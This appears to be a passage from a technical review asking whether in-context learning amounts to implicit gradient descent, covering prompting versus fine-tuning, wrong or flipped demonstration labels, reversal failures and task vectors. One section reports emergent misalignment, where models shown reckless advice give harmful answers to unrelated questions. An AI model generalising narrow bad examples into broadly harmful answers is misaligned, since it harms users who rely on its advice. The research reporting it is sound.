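Besides reordering demonstrations, Shen and colleagues compared the outputs of prompted and fine-tuned models. They gave LLaMA-7B one, two, four or eight demonstrations from AGNews, CB, SST-2 or RTE. They fine-tuned copies of the model on the same demonstrations for 200 epochs (passes through the data), trying four learning rates, and tested these copies without demonstrations. They trained all the weights in some copies, but to test the sub-model version, they trained only the value matrix of one layer, in the middle or near the top of the network.

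They used three measures. Accuracy counts an answer as correct only if the right label is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. If a model gives "The" 40%, "positive" 35% and "negative" 25%, it is wrong about a positive review, although a comparison of just the two labels would count it as right. Token overlap is the share of the ten most probable tokens that two outputs have in common. Overlap cosine similarity also takes the probabilities into account:

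OCS = Σ p₁(t)p₂(t) / √(Σ p₁(t)² × Σ p₂(t)² × (10 − n))

The sums run over the n shared tokens, and p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities of a token. If all ten tokens are shared, the last factor is 1. If six are shared and their probabilities have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the score is 0.8/√4 = 0.4. The measure is crude when few tokens are shared. With only one shared token, the score is always 1/√9, or 0.33, even if one model gives that token a probability of 90% and the other 0.1%.

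As a baseline, Shen and colleagues compared outputs from prompts that contained the same demonstrations in different orders. On both overlap measures, reordering the demonstrations changed the output less than replacing the prompt with any kind of fine-tuning did. Prompting was also more accurate than fine-tuning in most settings, and on AGNews the accuracy gap was similar in models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

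With only one demonstration, some form of fine-tuning was about as accurate as prompting on each dataset, but the form differed between datasets, and its output probabilities still differed from those of prompting. Adding a second demonstration also typically raised accuracy more with prompting than with fine-tuning.

The baseline is hard to meet because two prompts with the same demonstrations share their weights and nearly all their text. Fine-tuned models also fell short of it when Shen and colleagues compared AGNews checkpoints from different learning rates and epochs. Most pairs had low overlap, except for early checkpoints that had hardly changed. Low overlap with prompting doesn't show that prompting isn't gradient descent, since two gradient descent runs can also differ from each other. For the strong version to hold, at least one fine-tuning run must still match prompting, and none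 of those they tried did.

### Overfitting and the choice of sub-model

Shen and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of fine-tuning to overfitting, and show that it improves with more examples:

| Dataset | Possible labels | Accuracy, 8 examples | Accuracy, 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| CB | 3 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| SST-2 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| RTE | 2 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

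The paper describes the fine-tuned model's accuracies with 512 examples as comparable to those from prompting with far fewer. With eight examples, the fine-tuned model did no better than guessing between the two labels on SST-2, and worse than that on RTE. A model can also lose accuracy by answering with a word that isn't a label, so these figures don't show how well it distinguished the two classes.

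Early studies often found that prompting generalised better than fine-tuning, but most of them compared a very large prompted model with a much smaller fine-tuned one. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) removed this difference by prompting and fine-tuning the same OPT models, which had 125 million to 30 billion parameters, with 16 examples at a time. Fine-tuning ran for 40 epochs. The two methods were about equally accurate on new examples from the same dataset.

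They also tested the models on HANS, a dataset designed to detect models that rely on shared words to judge whether one sentence implies another. The 13-billion-parameter model was 11 points more accurate on HANS when fine-tuned on RTE than when prompted. At 30 billion parameters, the fine-tuned model was 2 points less accurate than the prompted one. Fine-tuning's lead in the smaller models is probably weak evidence of how it generalises, because its reported advantage is the same over all five prompted models up to 6.7 billion parameters, which suggests that these prompted models were all guessing.

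Mosbach and colleagues conclude that prompting and fine-tuning are more similar than people had thought. Their evidence is that the two methods reach similar accuracy, but unrelated methods could do that too. Their results still make it plausible that much of the accuracy gap in Shen and colleagues' experiment came from how the experiment was set up. Mosbach and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the label words and used labelled evaluation data to choose the best checkpoints, and both choices make fine-tuning look better.

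Overfitting could also explain part of the gap in probabilities. Once a model gives the label a probability of 99.9%, the other nine tokens in its top ten share at most 0.1%, and the task has little influence on which tokens these are, but token overlap gives each of them the same weight as the label. Comparing only the labels, and stopping training when the fine-tuned model is as confident as the prompted one, would avoid this problem. Mishra and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were often badly calibrated, which suggests that these changes would affect the result.

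Another explanation for the accuracy gap, from Shen and colleagues, is that a prompted model recognises the task and uses what it already knows. That seems right for sentiment, but fine-tuning may often do much the same. When Gröger and colleagues trained only one fixed vector per layer, average accuracy on their 17 tasks rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA. A fixed vector can't contain a procedure for judging each input, so the original model must already have had most of the ability. The gap on familiar tasks may therefore arise because eight examples are enough for a prompt to activate the ability but too few for gradient descent to do so.

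The results for the sub-model version are much weaker evidence. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, so there are more than four billion ways to choose which value matrices to train, and Shen and colleagues tried only single layers.

Even a complete search would miss important cases like TINT, a network that fine-tunes a smaller one during its forward pass. TINT holds the smaller model's weights in its activations, but Shen and colleagues' definition assumes that they are among the language model's own weights. They also trained the value matrices to reduce the language model's loss, whereas an internal regression would reduce its own squared error, and choosing different matrices would not remove this difference.

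### Learning an artificial grammar

Film reviews and news topics make it hard to separate learning from prior knowledge. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, therefore used artificial grammars that generate meaningless strings. In one grammar, for example, the symbol A10 becomes either "3 1" or "1 2 3", and higher-level rules combine such pieces into longer strings. The researchers gave 18 models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, the same strings either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, without instructions.

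They argue that comparing the probabilities the two methods give to grammatical strings would be unfair, because the prompted model has different weights and a different input from the fine-tuned one. For example, a prompted model might have a loss of 1.0 on grammatical strings and 1.3 on ungrammatical ones, while a fine-tuned model has a loss of 0.5 on both. The fine-tuned model predicts the strings better, but its loss doesn't distinguish the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones.

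The test compares each model's loss on grammatical strings with its loss on altered strings, which break the rules because one token was added, deleted or replaced. The score is the probability that a random grammatical string has a lower loss than a random altered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

With enough examples, such as 512, fine-tuning scored above 0.99 in every model. Average scores for prompting with up to 32 examples ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. When Ghosh and colleagues matched the number of examples, fine-tuning scored higher than prompting in most models, and its lead grew with more examples. Prompting came close in Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B.

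Fine-tuning did better than prompting on these grammars, the reverse of the result on Shen and colleagues' tasks. A likely reason is that pretraining data contains plenty of sentiment and news text but not this grammar. Prompting also depended more than fine-tuning on which symbols the grammar used. It did worst with tokens that are rare in pretraining data, even though the rules were the same. If prompting worked by fine-tuning the model, unfamiliar material should affect both methods about equally, because both start from the same weights.

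Fine-tuning usually worked best after several epochs, with medians from 7.5 for Llama 2 to 37 for Llama 3, but repeating the examples in the prompt made prompting worse. Repeating the list in the prompt would act like a second epoch in sequential descent and have no effect in full-batch descent, where the average loss would stay the same. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the worse results to repeated examples taking up space in the context.

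These epoch counts are far below the 200 in Shen and colleagues' experiment, but that doesn't prove 200 was too many. An epoch of 1,024 strings in batches of eight has 128 steps, whereas an epoch of full-batch descent has one.

To test generalisation beyond the training grammar, Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules, for example by replacing "1 2 3" with "1 3 2". Prompting and fine-tuning scored about equally, and both did well only on the grammar with one changed rule. This is not strong evidence that they generalise alike, because neither method had any information about the changes, and even a model that had learned the original rules perfectly would reject many strings from the new grammar. On MNLI, a natural-language dataset, fine-tuning scored higher than prompting both on the genres it had trained on and on new ones.

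They also correlated the two methods' losses across test strings to check whether the same strings were easy or hard under both. The correlations were positive but below 0.8, and tended to fall as the number of examples grew. They conclude that models recognise patterns in similar ways under prompting and fine-tuning at first, but in increasingly different ways as they learn the language better.

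The high correlations with few examples are weak evidence of a shared mechanism because both methods start from the same pretrained model. If neither has changed it much, their losses will correlate even if the methods work differently. The fall in correlation with more examples is harder to interpret. If both methods assigned every string its exact probability, their losses would be perfectly correlated, so greater proficiency alone shouldn't lower the correlation. But most of the grammar's choices are equally likely, so the true loss per token probably varies little, and small errors could dominate the correlation. Testing this would require the correlation between two fine-tuning runs on different strings at the same level of proficiency.

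### Reversals and deductions

In-context learning and fine-tuning differ most clearly in how they generalise from facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of statements or put the statements in its prompt, then asked it about things that followed from them.

One dataset has 3,600 descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always comes before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the test, the model is given the description and has to pick the matching name from four options. It was almost always right with the whole dataset in its prompt, but almost never right after fine-tuning, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had come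 after a description in training.

Gradient descent on a sentence that gives a name and then a description makes the description more probable after the name, but the loss doesn't require the name to become more probable after the description. When the sentence is in the prompt instead, attention can find the matching description and retrieve the name next to it.

Prompting had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on 100 comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Unfamiliar words may be part of the reason, since prompting also did much worse on the celebrity dataset when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the names with nonsense. They also tested 69 simple syllogisms, with premises such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Fine-tuning drew the conclusions at a rate better than chance, but prompting did much better.

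The largest dataset has 2,200 short documents about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real ones. Prompting was again better overall, although for the largest datasets the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents. Its advantage almost disappeared when the only known fact about a category was which larger category it belonged to. Fine-tuning also produced some correct reversals on this dataset, possibly because other facts in the documents pointed to the same answer. A smaller Gemini model did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning on some questions, including syllogisms.

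In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found a similar gap in Qwen2.5 models. They wrote 75 invented news items and 375 questions about their consequences. For example, one item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) × y, and one question is about the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Models with at least 3 billion parameters did well when the news was in the prompt but poorly after plain fine-tuning on it. Smaller models struggled even with the news in the prompt.

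In both studies, better training data mostly closed the gap between fine-tuning and prompting. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out what followed from the statements and added this to the training data. Fine-tuning then often beat prompting. Park and colleagues had the model write questions about the news and answer them with the news in its prompt. Larger models trained on these questions and answers did almost as well as with prompting on maths and coding. So the weights can store the information in a usable form, but gradient descent on the original statements doesn't store it that way.

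This is a serious problem for the strong version, but statements of fact are not demonstrations of a task, so a defender could say that the model looks up facts in its prompt but uses gradient descent to learn from demonstrations. In one experiment closer to ordinary in-context learning, Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure for transforming formulas, which turns bˣ into xᵇ and "sin" into "meep", and demonstrated it with worked examples. Prompting was generally better than fine-tuning with few examples, but adding more improved fine-tuning and barely helped prompting. They describe these results as preliminary, but the different learning curves still count against the claim that both methods extract the same update from each example.

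### Broad misbehaviour from narrow examples

Prompting and fine-tuning can also generalise in similar, surprising ways. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Demonstrations in a prompt can have the same effect. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports. On 35 questions unrelated to these or other risky subjects, 28.6% of its answers were misaligned after the financial examples and 31.4% after the sports examples.

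The strong version predicts this kind of similarity, which is less trivial than two classifiers correcting mistakes on the same film reviews. But the effect depended heavily on how the prompt presented the examples. When the same harmful answers appeared as documents to consult, the figures fell to 1.1% and 1.4%. In a related test, an instruction to continue in the style of the documents raised the rate from 0% to 68%.

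The model therefore seems to adopt the behaviour when it treats the context as a pattern to follow. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary instruction following would predict this too. Fine-tuning on demonstrations and on documents might show the same contrast, but they did not fine-tune the models for comparison. The effect of the financial examples was strongest with two to eight examples, and the model refused more often when there were more.

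Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples. These results would be hard to reconcile with a mechanism present in every transformer, unless safety training hides its effects in some models.

### Why the two versions predict different generalisation

If the strong version of the account is right, the prompted and fine-tuned models should agree on reversed questions and new grammars as well as on queries that resemble the demonstrations. A difference in how they generalise from the same examples contradicts this prediction, but only if the comparison includes the right kind of fine-tuning.

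The sub-model version makes no such prediction, because gradient descent on two different models can generalise differently even if the examples are the same. Suppose a model computes f(x), and a small gradient step on example x₁ has the error signal e. The step changes the output for another input x₂ by about

e × (∇f(x₁) · ∇f(x₂))

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. What the model learns from x₁ therefore carries over to x₂ only if the two gradients are similar. For a small linear model inside the network, this is the dual form's e × (h₁ · h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states that it takes as inputs.

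If the whole language model's gradients for x₁ and x₂ are perpendicular, a gradient step on x₁ does not change its output for x₂. If the hidden states for x₁ and x₂ are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), a step on x₁ with an error signal of 0.5 changes the small model's output for x₂ by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Both models use gradient descent, but only the small one generalises from x₁ to x₂.

This flexibility also makes the sub-model version hard to test, because suitable hidden states could produce almost any pattern of generalisation. Nor does it explain the reversals by itself. Suppose the small model learns to turn the vector (1, 0), for a name, into (0, 1), for a description. One gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 1 gives the matrix

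```
| 0  0 |
| 1  0 |
```

which turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) as required. But it turns the description (0, 1) into (0, 0), not back into the name. The small model can answer the reversed question only if the network also trains it on the pair in the other direction. A defender of the sub-model version would have to show that the network does this, or accept that it retrieves facts from its prompt in some other way.

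## What happens when the demonstration labels are wrong or replaced

Gradient descent fits a model to whatever labels the training data contain. A model fine-tuned on film reviews that all have the wrong label should start to label positive reviews as negative. If a model gives the same answers whether the labels in its prompt are right or wrong, it therefore seems to be doing something other than gradient descent.

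When reviews are randomly given one of two labels, about half the labels are correct, so together they don't indicate which label belongs to which kind of review. Flipped labels are consistently wrong, so a good learner should learn the reversed task from them. Labels can also be replaced with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so that the model can't rely on what the labels usually mean.

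### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 datasets in all, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones usually lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks, and prompts with random labels still did much better than prompts with no demonstrations. When every label was wrong, GPT-J kept 97% of its gain from demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks but lost nearly 10 points on classification.

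Other changes to the demonstrations often lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show the model the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. They wrote that if learning means picking up the connection between inputs and labels, their findings suggest that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time".

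One of the models tested, MetaICL, is a version of GPT-2 further trained on many tasks presented as demonstrations. It lost only 0.1 to 0.9 points with random labels. This weakens the case for extrapolating from the toy studies, where training on a similar objective produced gradient descent. The results probably differ because the toy models needed the answers in the prompt, whereas a natural task can often be recognised from its usual labels, even without correct answers.

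The small losses are partly a floor effect. Several of the models were hardly better than guessing on many datasets when they predicted labels directly, so random labels could not lower their scores much. Some losses were also much larger than the average, such as nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a dataset of financial news.

### Flipped and meaningless labels in larger models

A year later, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023) found that some large models do follow wrong labels. The experiments used 16 demonstrations per class, and the results were averaged over six tasks. Flipping all the labels lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3% to 22.5%, so the model mostly gave the reversed answers. Reversing every answer would have lowered its accuracy to 9.7%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the accuracy of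 the original GPT-3 models fell to about the level of random guessing but not below it.

With "foo" and "bar" as labels, Google's PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did no better than chance on RTE, while the 540-billion-parameter version did much better. Instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) also made PaLM better at learning meaningless labels, but less likely to follow flipped ones. With flipped labels, the instruction-tuned versions never scored below chance, whereas the accuracy of ordinary PaLM fell as low as 31%.

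In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) proposed that in-context learning involves two abilities. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the inputs and labels and then applying what pretraining taught. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from inputs to labels. To separate the two, they compared correct labels, random labels and abstract labels such as numbers on 16 datasets, using models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They reassigned the numbers to the classes for each prompt because even "0" was biased towards "negative".

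Accuracy with random labels was above chance even in the smallest models, but it stayed about the same as models got larger and prompts got longer, while accuracy with abstract labels rose. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. Min and colleagues' result therefore applies more to small models and short prompts than to in-context learning in general. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, later found that the abilities tested by random and abstract labels compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

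A model that learns from random labels loses accuracy, so the random-label condition doesn't measure recognition alone. This loss could hide better recognition in large models. Success with abstract labels doesn't prove that a model learns by gradient descent. A model that recognises sentiment only has to find out whether 0 or 1 stands for "positive", and one clear example could be enough. Pan and colleagues accept that models may map abstract labels back to concepts from pretraining, which they describe as an advanced form of task recognition.

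### Changes in probability

Demonstration labels can have a large effect on a model's predictions without changing its accuracy. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) therefore also measured the probabilities that LLaMA and Falcon models gave to the labels, with anywhere from zero demonstrations to as many as would fit in the prompt. On SST-2, random labels lowered LLaMA-2 70B's average log likelihood for the right label by 0.51, which corresponds to multiplying the probability by 0.6. A drop from 95% to 57%, for example, would leave the answer right and the accuracy unchanged.

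LLaMA-2 70B did worse with random labels than with correct ones on all nine datasets. The gap was 0.80 on AG News but only 0.04 on MRPC, a paraphrase task. Smaller models also usually did worse with random labels wherever correct demonstrations had helped them beat guessing. Kossen and colleagues suggest reasons besides the choice of measure why Min and colleagues saw little effect: they used only 16 demonstrations, mostly small models, and some tasks on which the models were close to guessing.

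To rule out recognition of a familiar task, Kossen and colleagues had the models guess which of two co-authors on the paper had written a private message. No model could have seen these messages in pretraining. All but one did better than chance, so those models must have used the labels in the prompt.

They then tested whether demonstrations can overcome a preference learned in pretraining. With flipped labels, the larger models eventually predicted the flipped label more often than chance, but remained less certain than with correct labels. For LLaMA-2 70B, this uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the predictions, was 0.17 higher on SST-2 and 1.00 higher on AG News, where the maximum entropy is about 1.39. The predictions levelled off before the prompt was full, and instructions that explained the flip helped only at first. Labels such as A and B were easier to learn than flipped labels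 but harder than the usual ones, and it made no difference which letter stood for which class.

The models also didn't give all demonstrations equal weight. Kossen and colleagues switched from correct to flipped labels halfway through some prompts and from flipped to correct in others. By the end, both kinds of prompt contained equal numbers of correct and flipped labels, but the predictions favoured whichever had come later. Like other order effects, this is evidence only against methods that treat all examples equally.

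Kossen and colleagues conclude that models learn from labels, but not as a conventional learning algorithm would. They judge the models against an idealised learner that follows any labels once it has enough data. A short fine-tuning run might also fall short of that standard, but they did not fine-tune the models for comparison.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot learn flipped labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do, so it would be zero for any model.

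With eight flipped demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy on SST-2 was 47.4%, down from 92.5% with correct ones. It followed the flipped labels on about half of the queries. One flipped demonstration lowered accuracy on sentiment tasks by only 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered it by more than 40, which suggests that longer prompts might reverse the model's answers completely.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model came to follow flipped labels for financial news, but it needed many more demonstrations than it did to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models tested learned flipped labels on tasks about a given text. These included Mamba models, which have no attention layers.

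The labels can also restrict which words a model is likely to output. *In-Context Fixation* tested six models of up to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as telling dogs from cats. When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was 12% or less. On a task with four animals, accuracy was 45% to 73% with random labels and 0% with one repeated label. Fine-tuning on eight examples of "cat" would also teach a model to answer "cat", so the repeated-label results are not evidence against the gradient descent account. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, models put 42% to 67% of the probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

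Correct labels are not always helpful either. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, edited SST-2 sentences to reverse their sentiment and updated the labels to match. For example, "I can say … that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say …", with the label "negative". In a control, they replaced the sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east", which made the sentiment labels arbitrary. Each prompt had 32 demonstrations, and the queries were ordinary, unedited sentences (accuracy in per cent):

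| Model | Zero-shot | Original demonstrations | Half edited | All edited | All neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.0 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
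| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

The last column resembles Min and colleagues' result in newer models, but it is weak evidence because most of these models were nearly perfect zero-shot and every prompt named the task. The edited sentences did much more harm, although their labels were correct. A learner that relies on single words would treat their labels as flipped, because "wonderful" now appears with the label "negative".

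Llama 2 7B seems to have learned a shortcut like this from the original demonstrations. Its accuracy on edited queries was 93.6% with no demonstrations, 48.0% with the original demonstrations and 88.7% with edited ones. Fine-tuning on the original demonstrations might well teach the same shortcut, so this result fits the gradient descent account better than it fits mere task recognition.

### Whether a few small steps would look the same

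A defender of the gradient descent account can reply that a pretrained model starts out with a good classifier, which a few small steps on wrong labels would barely change. Take a model whose log-odds for "positive" are w for a good review and −w for a bad one. If w starts at 2, the model gives the right label a probability of 88%. The gradient of the loss is −0.12 on a correct label and 0.88 on a wrong one. After one full-batch step, the probability of the true label is:

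| Learning rate | Correct labels | Random labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 83% | 75% |
| 3 | 91% | 70% | 34% |

With the smaller step, the model still gives the right answer whether the labels are correct, random or flipped, much like a small language model. With the larger step, random labels lower the probability of the right answer without changing the model's answer. Flipped labels reverse the answer, but the model is less certain than it is with correct labels. Kossen and colleagues found the same pattern. The plateau they found is also consistent with this account, because a step on the average loss doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations.

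The reply explains less well why demonstrations help. In the example, correct labels raise the probability only from 88% to 91%, and random labels lower it. But in Min and colleagues' experiments, prompts with random labels kept most of the improvement over zero-shot that correct labels gave.

Gradient descent could improve accuracy even with wrong labels by correcting a label bias. Suppose the model adds a constant b = −3 to its log-odds, which makes them −1 for good reviews and −5 for bad ones, so it calls every review negative. The gradient for b is the average predicted probability of "positive" minus the share of demonstrations with that label, or 0.14 − 0.5 = −0.36. If a step with a learning rate of 3 changes only b, the log-odds become about 0.1 and −3.9, and every answer is right. This works even if the labels are on the wrong reviews, as long as half of them are "positive".

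A real gradient descent step would also change w, so the descent would have to learn how common each label is faster than it learns which reviews the labels belong to. Something similar may have happened in Krishna Kumar's experiment on QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Eight demonstrations with flipped labels raised accuracy from 40.6% to 71.6%.

If correcting label bias were the main benefit, an uneven mix of labels should do a lot of harm. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* by prompting and fine-tuning three models on the same 16 examples. When the mix went from nearly even to very uneven, GPT-J's average score fell from 49.9 to 35.3 with fine-tuning, but only from 50.6 to 45.9 with prompting. The smaller drop with prompting makes label bias a less convincing explanation, although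 *In-Context Fixation* shows that prompting fails badly when only one label is left.

Wang and colleagues also ran the most relevant comparison so far, fine-tuning and prompting with the same wrong labels. On the binary tasks, neither method did much better than guessing even with correct labels. These are the average scores (F1, out of 100) on the three datasets with more than two classes:

| Model | Method | No wrong labels | 25% wrong | 50% wrong | 75% wrong | All wrong |
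|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Fine-tuning | 42.6 | 33.6 | 25.0 | 18.5 | 13.8 |
| GPT-2 Large | Prompting | 21.9 | 22.3 | 19.5 | 18.8 | 17.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 41.9 | 33.2 | 24.5 | 20.3 | 13.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | Prompting | 33.7 | 34.1 | 29.0 | 26.1 | 23.6 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 42.4 | 38.5 | 28.1 | 19.1 | 12.4 |
| GPT-J | Prompting | 40.6 | 36.0 | 29.2 | 23.3 | 20.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that prompting is less sensitive to wrong labels than fine-tuning. The difference is clear in the GPT-2 models, though GPT-2 Large's scores had little room to fall. In GPT-J, the largest of the three models, the two methods stay within 3 points of each other until more than half of the labels are wrong. Over all six datasets, Wang and colleagues' trend lines for GPT-J fall by 19.8 points with fine-tuning and 18.7 with prompting as the labels go from all correct to all wrong.

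The experiment doesn't settle the small-step reply, because Wang and colleagues chose the fine-tuning settings by grid search and did not limit the runs to a few small steps. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) has the same limitation. On a navigation task with "Yes" and "No" swapped, fine-tuning did much better than prompting, but it would also do better if prompting were a much shorter run of gradient descent.

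A decisive test would be to fine-tune a model on correct demonstrations, with just enough steps to raise the probability of the right answers as much as prompting does, and then repeat the fine-tuning with the same settings on random and flipped labels. The log-odds of the right answers could then be compared with those of the original model prompted with the same labels. If they fell much more under fine-tuning than under prompting, the small-step reply would fail. No one appears to have run this comparison.

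The test should also include unfamiliar labels, because prompts can greatly change some probabilities. In *In-Context Fixation*, demonstrations with the labels "very positive" and "very negative" raised the probability of "very" from below 0.1% to between 74% and 98%, an increase of about 8 or more in log-odds. Reversing the classifier in the example takes an increase of only 2. Implicit descent would therefore have to learn what all the demonstrations have in common faster than it learns what distinguishes them. Ordinary fine-tuning may do this too, since examples with the same format push the weights in similar directions, but the steps would have to be large in at least some respects.

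## Task vectors and function vectors as an alternative explanation

Demonstrations can help a model even when their labels are wrong, perhaps because they mainly show it which familiar task to do. In 2023, two groups independently found a mechanism inside models that fits this idea. On their account, the model compresses the demonstrations into one vector that represents the task, and its later layers do the task with abilities they already have from pretraining. The model therefore doesn't need to learn the task from the demonstrations.

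### Copying a task from one prompt to another

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the right answer is "Yellow". They proposed that the lower layers compute a vector θ from the demonstrations S, and that the upper layers compute the answer from θ and the query x:

answer = f(x, θ(S))

An ordinary prompt can't show whether the computation divides this way, because the lower layers can also draw on the query and the upper layers on the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues therefore separated the two parts:

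1. Put the demonstrations in a prompt with a dummy query, such as "Plum →".
2. Copy the hidden state of the final arrow after a chosen layer. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on the real query alone, "Corn →", and replace the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the copied one.
4. Let the remaining layers produce the answer.

They tested seven LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia models, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, on 18 tasks with one-token answers. The best layer for the transfer, which they chose on separate data, was always around the middle of the network. On average, the task vector kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting, compared with 10% to 20% for the query alone. These are some of the results for LLaMA 13B (accuracy in per cent):

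| Task | Example | Query alone | Task vector | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | happy → sad | 19 | 74 | 80 |
| Capitals | France → Paris | 17 | 84 | 86 |
| Past tense | go → went | 1 | 100 | 98 |
| Next letter | a → b | 31 | 100 | 94 |
| Previous letter | b → a | 5 | 34 | 50 |
| French to English | bonjour → hello | 25 | 54 | 72 |

Some task vectors performed far worse than the average. In the smallest Pythia model, the task vector for translating English into Spanish reached 26%, compared with 76% for demonstrations.

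In another test, Hendel and colleagues left demonstrations of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector of a different task. With demonstrations of "next letter" and the vector for "convert to upper case", the model gave the upper-case letter 77% of the time. The upper layers could still attend to the demonstrations, but the vector mostly determined the output.

This result counts against the strong version of the gradient descent account, in which the demonstrations in effect update every attention layer. When the model runs on "Corn →" alone, the upper layers have no demonstrations to attend to and so receive no such update, yet most of the accuracy remains. A defender would have to say that the important updates all happen in the lower layers.

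The experiment doesn't rule out gradient descent in those lower layers. Suppose the layers fitted a small internal model to the demonstrations by gradient descent and wrote its weights into the arrow's hidden state. Copying that state would copy the weights too, and the experiment would give the same result. The experiment shows that the vector is sufficient for the task, but not how the model computed the vector. Hendel and colleagues call the first half of the process a "learning algorithm" without specifying which one, and they list this gap among their limitations.

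### Building a vector from selected attention heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the task information. They used causal mediation analysis, which changes one part of a network at a time and measures the effect on the answer:

1. Run the model on prompts with ten correct demonstrations of a task, and average each head's output at the last token.
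2. Shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, so that "hot" might be followed by "small", and run the model again.
3. During this second run, replace the output of one head with its average from step 1.
4. Record how much the probability of the right answer rises. If it goes from 10% to 16%, the head's effect is 0.06.
5. Repeat this for all heads and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect.

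"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" selects ten of GPT-J's 448 attention heads and defines the function vector for a task as the sum of their average outputs on that task. These heads attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations, so the vector probably combines information from several demonstrations.

Todd and colleagues then added the vector to the last token's hidden state, about a third of the way through the network. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and French translation. It covers only queries that the model answers correctly with ten proper demonstrations, so 100% would mean that the vector fully replaces the demonstrations.

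| Model | Added vector | Shuffled demonstrations | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 39.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-J | Average hidden state | 79.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-J | Function vector | 90.8 | 57.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 52.3 | 8.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | Function vector | 96.5 | 83.8 |

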